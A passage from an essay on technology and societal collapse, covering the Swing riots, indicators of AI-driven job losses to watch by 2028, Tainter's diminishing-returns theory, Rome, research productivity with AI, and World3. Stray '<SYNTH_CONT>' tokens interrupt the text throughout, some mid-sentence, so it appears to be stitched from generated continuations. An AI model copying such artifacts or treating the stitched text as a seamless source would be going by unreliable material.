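If Crafts is right, the pause is a poor precedent for the shift of income from workers to owners that Citrini expects AI to cause. It is still a good precedent for political trouble, because a labourer who can't afford bread has the same grievance whether pay is low or prices are high.

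### The Swing riots

Threshing grain by hand was farm workers' main winter job until farmers began to buy threshing machines. In August 1830, labourers in Kent started breaking the machines, and riots spread across much of England over the following months. Many farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary leader, "Captain Swing".

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned the machines, then matched the locations to records of nearly 3,000 incidents. About 26 per cent of parishes with a machine had a riot, compared with about 14 per cent of other parishes.

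Farmers might have bought machines where relations with labourers were already bad, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soils. Heavy soils suit wheat, which the early machines threshed best. Parishes with more heavy soil had more machines and more riots, which suggests that the machines were a cause, provided that soil didn't encourage rioting in some other way. The effect of the machines depended on how well people could adjust to them. There was less rioting where labourers could find other work, and more where landowners had enclosed common land and left them poorer.

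Machines were only one cause of the riots, because three-quarters of the parishes that had them stayed quiet. The government survived easily. It hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that places near the riots became more likely to elect reformers in 1831, which helped bring about the Reform Act of 1832. The act gave the vote to more of the middle class but not to the labourers, and in 1834 Parliament made poor relief harsher. Britain went through decades of protest and reform without collapsing.

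AI has not yet displaced even young Americans in exposed jobs as quickly as the power loom displaced hand-loom weavers. Their employment in those jobs has shrunk by about 3 per cent a year since 2022, while the number of weavers fell by 8 per cent a year, from about 240,000 in 1830 to about 43,000 in 1850. The threshing machine took hold more slowly than the power loom, and had been spreading for more than forty years by 1830. Citrini's scenario, in which office workers have about two years to adjust, would be much faster than any of these.

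Office workers also differ from the farm labourers, who had no vote, few savings and little to do with banks. Office workers can vote for politicians who promise to help them, which makes reform more likely and revolt less necessary. But they also have mortgages, so their job losses could hurt lenders, which was not a risk with the labourers.

### What to watch by 2028

The table gives figures that would support or count against the breakdown scenarios in the United States. The cut-offs are judgments, set well outside normal variation.

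| Measure | Latest figure | Would support the scenarios by 2028 | Would count against them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unemployment | 4.0% | Above 8% | Below 5% |
| Employment gap in exposed jobs, ages 22–25 | 19% | Above 30% | Below 10% |
| The same gap, ages 35–49 | None | Above 10% | Still none |
| Job separations in exposed occupations | Falling | Rising faster than in other occupations | Flat or falling |
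| Layoffs that companies attribute to AI | About 5,000 a month | Above 200,000 a month | Below 20,000 a month |
| Long-serving displaced workers who have found new jobs | About 66% (January 2024) | Below 50% | Above 65% |

The gap for workers aged 35 to 49 matters most because they have the mortgages that Citrini worries about and the experience and connections that would make Turchin's counter-elites dangerous. If the gap kept growing only for younger workers, a lost generation of graduates would be more likely than a financial crisis.

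The last row comes from a government survey conducted every two years, and the next one is in January 2028. In January 2010, after the financial crisis, the survey found only 49 per cent back in work, so even a figure that low would indicate severe hardship rather than imminent collapse.

High unemployment alone would not show that AI was responsible, because a stock market crash or higher interest rates could also cause it. If AI were the cause, the occupations most exposed to it should lose the most jobs while their industries' output held steady or grew. Low unemployment could also hide the damage, since the product manager in Citrini's scenario counts as employed while driving for Uber. An early sign of the financial scenario would be falling pay among experienced office workers who change jobs, followed by missed mortgage payments from borrowers with good credit.

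The government's response matters as much as the job losses in whether political breakdown follows. If several of these measures passed their upper limits and Congress still hadn't agreed on help for displaced workers by the end of 2028, Turchin's forecast would look much stronger. If Congress acted as fast as it did in 2020, even 10 per cent unemployment would be more likely to lead to reform than revolt.

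## What studies of collapse show about the role of technology

In Joseph Tainter's theory, complex societies respond to almost every problem by adding organisation, and the resources needed to maintain it eventually bring some of them down. Congress would be adding organisation, for example, if it answered mass job losses with new benefits, taxes and retraining schemes. Technology matters to the theory because it can increase or reduce the resources that organisation requires.

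### Tainter's curve

Soldiers, scribes and tax collectors don't grow food, so other people have to feed them. Societies accept this burden because each new layer of organisation solves a problem. But the political scientist Homer-Dixon explains that they usually try the solutions that work best and take the fewest resources first, so later layers tend to take more resources or achieve less. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's review of Tainter's 1988 book, Tainter finds these diminishing returns in farming, mining, education and research as well as in government.

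In this invented example, each layer costs 10 units a year.

| Layers | Extra benefit from the last layer | Total benefit | Total cost | Left for the people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 25 | 65 | 20 | 45 |
| 3 | 15 | 80 | 30 | 50 |
| 4 | 5 | 85 | 40 | 45 |
| 5 | −5 | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| 6 | −15 | 65 | 60 | 5 |

Total benefits rise until the fourth layer, but people are best off with three. With five layers, they get the same benefits as with three but pay 50 units instead of 30. Tainter's own graph marks this stage as one of very high risk. With six layers, people have 5 units left, and they would have 30 if everything above the first layer disappeared. In this sense, collapse can cost less than keeping all six layers, because even if the breakdown destroyed 100 units of wealth, people would make up the loss in four years.

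A society may go past three layers because new problems keep arriving. Suppose invaders will take 20 units a year unless the state spends 10 on a larger army. Raising the army is the right decision, but it leaves people with 40 units instead of 50. After three such threats, and three equally sensible decisions, they have 20 units left, which is less than they would have in a one-layer society that the invaders ignored.

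The reviewer wonders why a state can't stop at the best point. Farmers can give up their least productive fields, and a government can close a laboratory and keep its discoveries. Government is harder to shrink. Taxpayers look for loopholes and officials write more rules to close them, while people who receive free bread come to expect it. The reviewer thinks that, if Tainter is right, this difficulty is the main reason societies collapse, and complains that Tainter scatters the point through the book.

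Tainter wrote that once returns are declining, collapse becomes "a mathematical likelihood", because a society with no reserves is likely, in time, to meet a disaster it can't absorb. If a well-supplied state would fall only to a disaster with a 1 in 500 chance each year, it has a 10 per cent chance of falling within 50 years. If its reserves shrink until a disaster with a 1 in 20 chance each year is enough, the chance rises to 92 per cent. This helps answer Roman's objection to theories that blame one drought or invasion, which is that most societies had survived many such shocks before the one that supposedly destroyed them.

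### Rome and the cost of conquest

Rome at first dealt with its problems by conquest. Each new province gave it treasure once and then needed governors and garrisons for centuries. If a province yielded 100 units of loot and 8 a year in tax but cost 10 a year to hold, the treasury wouldn't fall behind for 50 years. Tainter thinks Spain and Macedonia cost more to run than they paid, and Cicero complained in 66 BC that only the province of Asia produced a surplus. When Rome ran out of rich neighbours to conquer, it still had to pay to hold the provinces it had.

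McKenzie (2025), in *Fragile, impermanent things*, interviewed Tainter about his theory for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Tainter described how Rome went through about 50 years of invasion and civil war in the third century. It recovered by enlarging its army and government at the expense of the peasants, who made up about 90 per cent of the population. Emperors also put less silver in the coins, and by the late 260s the main silver coin contained less than 5 per cent silver. Tainter thinks most emperors acted rationally and faced problems they had no means of solving.

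This account doesn't easily explain why the eastern half of the empire outlived the western half by centuries, since the two had much the same laws, taxes and bureaucracy. The East was richer and its core provinces were harder to invade, so wealth and geography must have mattered as well as complexity. In the seventh century, Arab armies took the East's most productive lands and halved its revenue. It survived by replacing its professional army with peasant militias, while most of its cities shrank to fortified hilltops. Tainter counts this as a collapse, though he also calls it his only example of a society that simplified and survived.

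Tainter also applies the theory to societies much smaller than Rome. Between about 900 and 1200, communities around Chaco Canyon, in what is now New Mexico, traded crops that ripened at different times at different altitudes. A central administration arranged the exchanges so that each community didn't have to. But as the network grew, the communities that joined were increasingly similar to existing members, so they added little protection against a bad harvest and still drew on the common stores.

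### Energy subsidies

A society can escape diminishing returns, at least for a while, if it finds a large new source of wealth. Tainter calls such sources energy subsidies, because they let a society support more organisation without its people working harder. Rome gained one through conquest, and modern societies have fossil fuels, which he says make complexity appear to be free.

A subsidy may not look like one at first. When England ran short of wood, people turned to coal, which was dirtier and cost more to extract and transport. The mines then flooded, and engineers built steam engines to pump them out. Those engines later powered factories and railways, although most workers waited decades to share in the gains, a delay known as the Engels' pause.

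Subsidies can also shrink. In the United States, an inflation-adjusted dollar spent on producing energy yielded 18 per cent less energy in 1976 than in 1960. When oil reached $140 a barrel in 2008, Tainter thought the end might be coming. He told McKenzie that he had not foreseen fracking, which made much more oil and gas available and, in his view, averted a major crisis. His mistake shows how hard it is to tell where a society is on the curve, since the next subsidy may already be on the way.

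Resilience's *The Tainterian dynamic and the advent of the ‘Great Simplification’* (2026) describes what Tainter calls the energy-complexity spiral. Cheap energy supports more organisation, which creates new problems that take more energy to solve. Cheap energy can therefore make a society richer but also more dependent on it, with more to lose if it runs out.

### Is AI a subsidy or another layer?

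AI uses energy instead of supplying it, so it isn't literally an energy subsidy. But it could have a similar effect by doing the work of officials, accountants and researchers with fewer resources. If AI halved the resources used by each layer in the table, the six-layer society would have 35 units left instead of 5. The fifth and sixth layers would still use more than they add, though, and the savings might encourage people to add a seventh.

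AI also has costs, including data centres, power lines and people to check its work. Suppose these come to 20 units a year. A three-layer society would save 15 on its organisation and end up 5 worse off. A four-layer society would break even, and a six-layer society would gain 10. On these figures, AI is most useful to a society that is already overburdened, and that society would then find it very hard to give AI up.

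indi.ca's *How AI Is A Sign Of Collapse* takes the pessimistic view. It groups AI with self-checkout tills and electric cars as a complication of existing technology that makes civilisation more fragile. That is too sweeping, because a complicated machine can make life simpler for its users. The argument is stronger where people use AI against one another. If AI halves the cost of a tax appeal and people file three times as many, the total cost of appeals rises by half, and the tax office then needs AI to answer them.

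In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) tries to place AI on a curve of human complexity since the domestication of fire. The paper treats AI as the latest of 14 milestones, about as important as the internet, and finds that complexity is peaking around now. The model assumes a bell-shaped curve and measures complexity in arbitrary units, so the peak depends heavily on how Modis chose and weighted the milestones.

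In interviews in August 2025 and February 2026, Resilience notes, Tainter was reluctant to apply his theory to current events. Donald, who interviewed him in *Why Complex Societies Collapse*, was surprised to hear him say there was nothing special about today's world. In the March 2025 interview with McKenzie, which covers computer chips, mobile phones and renewable energy but not AI, Tainter said technology was not his field. He didn't expect a civil war in the United States and thought people would "muddle through", as they always have.

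He is more worried about energy and how much countries depend on one another. He hopes renewable energy will succeed, but doubts that a society without liquid fuels could increase its energy supply quickly in a crisis. The shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic made him think that a total breakdown of globalisation could cause a collapse. He thinks a collapse today would kill billions of people, so it would no longer be the less burdensome option.

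### Are ideas getting harder to find?

New technology could keep supplying subsidies if research stayed productive. Tainter doubts it will, because scientists have already made the easy discoveries. Charles Darwin and Gregor Mendel could work largely alone, while much of today's science needs large teams and expensive equipment.

Tainter tested this on American patents with the economist José Lobo and the geographer Deborah Strumsky. They concluded in *Complexity and the productivity of innovation* (2010) that optimism about future innovation may be unwarranted. Tainter told McKenzie that patents per inventor fell by around 22 per cent in their data, which covered about 3 million patents from 1974 to 2012. Gilbert, in *The End of Invention?*, quotes him as expecting the system of innovation to become "either unproductive or unaffordable".

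The 22 per cent fall is slower than that phrase suggests. It is about 0.65 per cent a year, so the total number of patents would have held steady if the number of inventors had grown at that rate. The measure also depends on how companies credit their staff. If the average number of inventors listed on a patent rose from two to 2.56, patents per inventor would fall by 22 per cent even if the extra people had done very little.

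*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found a much steeper decline with a different measure. It divided the growth rate of an output, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the number of researchers working on it. The number of transistors has kept doubling at its old pace, known as Moore's law, but this now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. By this measure, each researcher achieves about 94 per cent less. Across the whole economy, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, according to the World Economic Forum (2017).

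This measure sets a high standard because it counts percentage growth. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 transistors counts as one doubling, and so does going from 1 billion to 2 billion, although the second adds a million times as many transistors. Research productivity can therefore fall by this measure even while each researcher adds more in absolute terms than before.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) offers the best evidence on the other side. Earlier work relied heavily on manufacturers and publicly traded companies. Fort and colleagues used census records of all American firms with employees, and found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. In the late 1970s, a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research could expect about 2.5 per cent more patents, and by the mid-2010s nearly 5 per cent more. Groundbreaking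 patents also became more common relative to spending.

One study found that a firm's patents predict its growth as well as they used to, but that firms grow more slowly for other reasons. It suggests that firms may be learning less from one another's inventions, and mentions that regulation and market structure can also affect growth. Tainter could argue that too much organisation is slowing growth, which the study doesn't test. But the finding about patents weakens his claim that researchers are running out of easy discoveries. Patents cover only some ideas, though, and the ones that matter most for growth may go unpatented.

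### Research with AI in 2026

AI has increased the number of papers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers who appear to use language models post 36 to 60 per cent more preprints a month, depending on the server. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on what those papers contribute and finds no similar increase in novelty or breakthroughs. In one study of 41.3 million papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, but the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63 per cent as they moved towards subjects with plenty of data.

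Some of the extra output creates work for other people. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of medical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, compared with one for every 2,828 in 2023. Someone has to check for invented references, and reviewers already have more papers to read. This part of science looks more like Tainter's extra layer than a subsidy.

These figures mostly describe people writing with AI. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (April 2026) instead compares 912 AI-written economics papers with human-written ones. Only seven of the AI papers, or 0.8 per cent, beat the median human paper on both the idea and its execution. Among human papers, the share would be about 25 per cent if the two qualities were unrelated, and up to 50 per cent if they always went together. Weak ideas accounted for 71 per cent of the gap between the AI and human papers.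 Models improved a lot later in 2026.

Other evidence from 2026 is more favourable to AI. A model can now put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours, which greatly reduces the effort needed for one kind of intellectual work. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI research there is moving at about twice its historical rate. In both mathematics and AI research, a computer can check much of the work. Gains may come more slowly in sociology or drug testing, where researchers have to wait for people to respond.

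Suppose a research project takes ten years of human work and AI can do 80 per cent of it almost instantly. The project then takes two years, so each researcher can finish five times as many projects. If research productivity halves every 13 years, that gain would offset about 30 years of ideas getting harder to find. After that, the old trend would resume unless AI took over more of the remaining work.

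AI could do more if the supply of automated researchers kept growing. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out two conditions for this. AI has to become able to do more kinds of research, because otherwise the tasks left to humans limit overall progress. It also has to need less computing power, so that the same chips can run more automated researchers. The paper compares these efficiency gains to population growth, which sustains the supply of ideas in models like Jones's. If either kind of progress stops, each round of improvement eventually yields less than the next one requires.

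*From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that automation could far outweigh the growing difficulty of research, but says it is unclear which effect is larger today. Most published evidence measures papers or patents. To show that the trend had reversed, researchers would need to find faster growth in things like crop yields or battery life for the same total spending, including spending on AI.

### Iron, horses and the size of states

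Technology has sometimes broken large states into small ones. Around 1200 BC, kingdoms fell across the eastern Mediterranean, and ironworking spread in the centuries that followed. Rulers could control the supply of bronze, as Kemp points out, but iron ore is common. Broadstreet's *Blood and Iron* argues that iron let small communities field armies that could compete with those of large kingdoms. A few Mycenaean kingdoms in Greece gave way to hundreds of city-states, at least a 50-fold increase, and small states also replaced the Hittite Empire.

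Iron weapons were still uncommon when most of the palaces burned, so iron probably did more to keep the region divided than to bring the kingdoms down. But cheap weapons help small groups only until someone organises their use on a larger scale, as Assyria later did when it equipped large armies with iron and conquered many of the small states.

Seshat, the historical databank that Turchin helped to found, shows this second effect more often. A study described in UCLA Anderson Review compared many explanations for why societies grew larger and more complex. Agriculture and military technology, chiefly cavalry and iron weapons, predicted growth best, while irrigation, money and religions with moralising gods were weaker predictors. One likely reason is that mounted raiders could destroy a small state, so the states that survived were those that united with their neighbours or conquered them.

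Another Seshat study, *Rise of the war machines*, examines where military technology came from. World population, contact between regions, ironworking and horse riding predicted new weapons. A state's own size and the sophistication of its government made little difference. A well-run state could not count on inventing the next weapon itself, or stop its enemies from getting it.

The Seshat databank covers about 35 areas and 370 states or other independent societies, most of them settled and fairly complex, at intervals of 100 years, according to *The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (2022). A kingdom that collapsed in 1180 BC and had a successor of similar size by 1110 might show no change between the entries for 1200 and 1100, so Seshat is more useful for explaining slow growth than sudden collapse. Six of the eight quantitative studies of social complexity in the review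 *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* use Seshat, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

### Technologies that disappeared

Some technologies vanished along with the states that used them. Mycenaean palaces kept accounts of goods such as sheep, oil and bronze in a script called Linear B. Perhaps a few dozen scribes worked at each major palace. When the palaces fell, nobody needed the accounts, and the script died out. Greeks had almost no writing for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

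Roman Britain lost much more everyday technology. In *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), the archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins describes how even modest Roman households used well-made pottery from distant workshops, and tiled roofs were common. During the fifth century, potters in most of Britain stopped using the wheel, and builders stopped working in brick and mortared stone. He thinks Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. Italy lost less, and in much of the eastern Mediterranean production continued at a high level until about 600.

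People abandoned the potter's wheel because skilled potters could no longer make a living, not because the knowledge was hard to preserve. A large Roman pottery needed thousands of customers, safe roads and coins in regular use, and these had disappeared. Farming and blacksmithing survived because a village could support them with local materials. AI is more like the Roman pottery industry than the village forge because it depends on a worldwide market to pay for its chips. A collapse could therefore end the production of AI even if every engineer survived.

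Ward-Perkins's account is also a reason not to judge a collapse only by its effect on rulers. Paying less tax may have been a relief to ordinary families, but they also lost good roofs and pots. Byzantine literature also suffered when the empire simplified. According to Tainter, little new writing appeared in that period apart from the lives of saints.

### World3 and *The Limits to Growth*

The best-known attempt to calculate a future collapse is World3, a computer model that Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used for *The Limits to Growth* (1972). It tracks population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources for the world as a whole. Each affects the others, often after a delay. For example, more industry raises food production but also pollution, which later reduces harvests and shortens lives.

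In the standard run, industry declines because resources become harder to extract. Suppose the world makes 25 units of new machinery a year and needs 15 to replace what wears out. If mines and oil wells take another 5, that leaves 5 for expansion. Once the remaining ore is so poor that they need 12, the stock of other machinery shrinks by 2 units a year. Food and health care then decline, and so does population. Tainter describes a similar mechanism, in which societies get diminishing returns from added organisation.

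In *The Limits to Growth* (1972), technology does not prevent collapse. One model run combines almost unlimited resources, strict pollution control, higher crop yields and perfect birth control, and growth still ends before 2100. In later versions of the model, technology can keep improving. In the "comprehensive technology" scenario, rapid progress cuts pollution and resource use and raises yields, and the world avoids collapse. Living standards still decline eventually, because technology takes up a growing share of investment.

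Gaya Herrington (2021) compared four World3 scenarios with data up to about 2020. Two fitted best: "comprehensive technology" and a version of "business as usual" with twice the original resources, in which pollution causes a collapse. The scenario in which people deliberately limit growth fitted worst. The two best-fitting scenarios had barely separated by 2020, so the data could not show whether the world was heading for a mild decline or a collapse.

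In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to match recent data. The new version still produced overshoot and collapse, with most of the peaks somewhat higher and a few years later than in the original standard run. They warned against relying on the curves after the peak, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse and the model's fixed relationships would no longer hold. The recalibration also kept the original equations, so it could test how well they fit the growth phase but not whether they describe the decline correctly.

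Economists have criticised World3 and its predecessor since the early 1970s. William Nordhaus complained about the lack of data and the absence of prices, which rise when a resource becomes scarce and encourage people to use less or find substitutes. A group at the University of Sussex found that steady technical progress of one or two per cent a year could postpone the collapse indefinitely. Defenders of the model reply that markets react late and that nobody pays the full price of pollution.

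Given the Sussex result, the central question is how fast technology improves, and AI could affect that rate. If AI sped up the design of cleaner factories and better crops, the comprehensive technology scenario would become more plausible. But World3 also includes the years it takes to build and install new equipment, and an AI that designed a better power plant in a week would not shorten that time. World3 has no variable for AI and cannot represent a war over it.

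### What past collapses can't measure

Tainter examines only three collapses in detail, those of Rome, the Maya and Chaco. A longer list would contain fewer independent cases than it appears to, because the Bronze Age kingdoms traded with and fought one another, and their falls around 1200 BC may amount to one event. Like Turchin's list of crises, a list of collapses also leaves out the societies that became equally complex and did not collapse. If a hundred societies reached five layers in the table and ten collapsed, a book about only those ten would make it seem that reaching five layers usually leads to collapse.

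Complexity is also hard to measure. Researchers can count officials or the ranks in an army, but they can't easily count what a Roman province gained from one more governor. Unless they can measure such benefits, they can't show whether returns were falling before a collapse or costs were merely rising. The anthropologist Edmund Leach was among the early critics who found the theory too simple and too universal. Kemp's data on state lifespans can't settle the question because they include changes of regime as well as collapses.

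Tainter expects outside powers to step in when a country starts to fall apart today, as they did in Syria. That makes a single country less likely to collapse completely. But nobody could step in if the whole global system, which Kemp calls the Global Goliath, failed.

No past society had machines that could do intellectual work, and such machines affect a basic assumption of Tainter's theory. In every case he studied, ten more officials meant ten more people to train and feed. A second copy of a trained model needs chips and electricity but no further training. If the copies are good enough, solving problems might take fewer resources as a society becomes more complex, which doesn't fit Tainter's curve. If people have to check everything the copies do, the resources needed could rise faster than they ever did in Rome.
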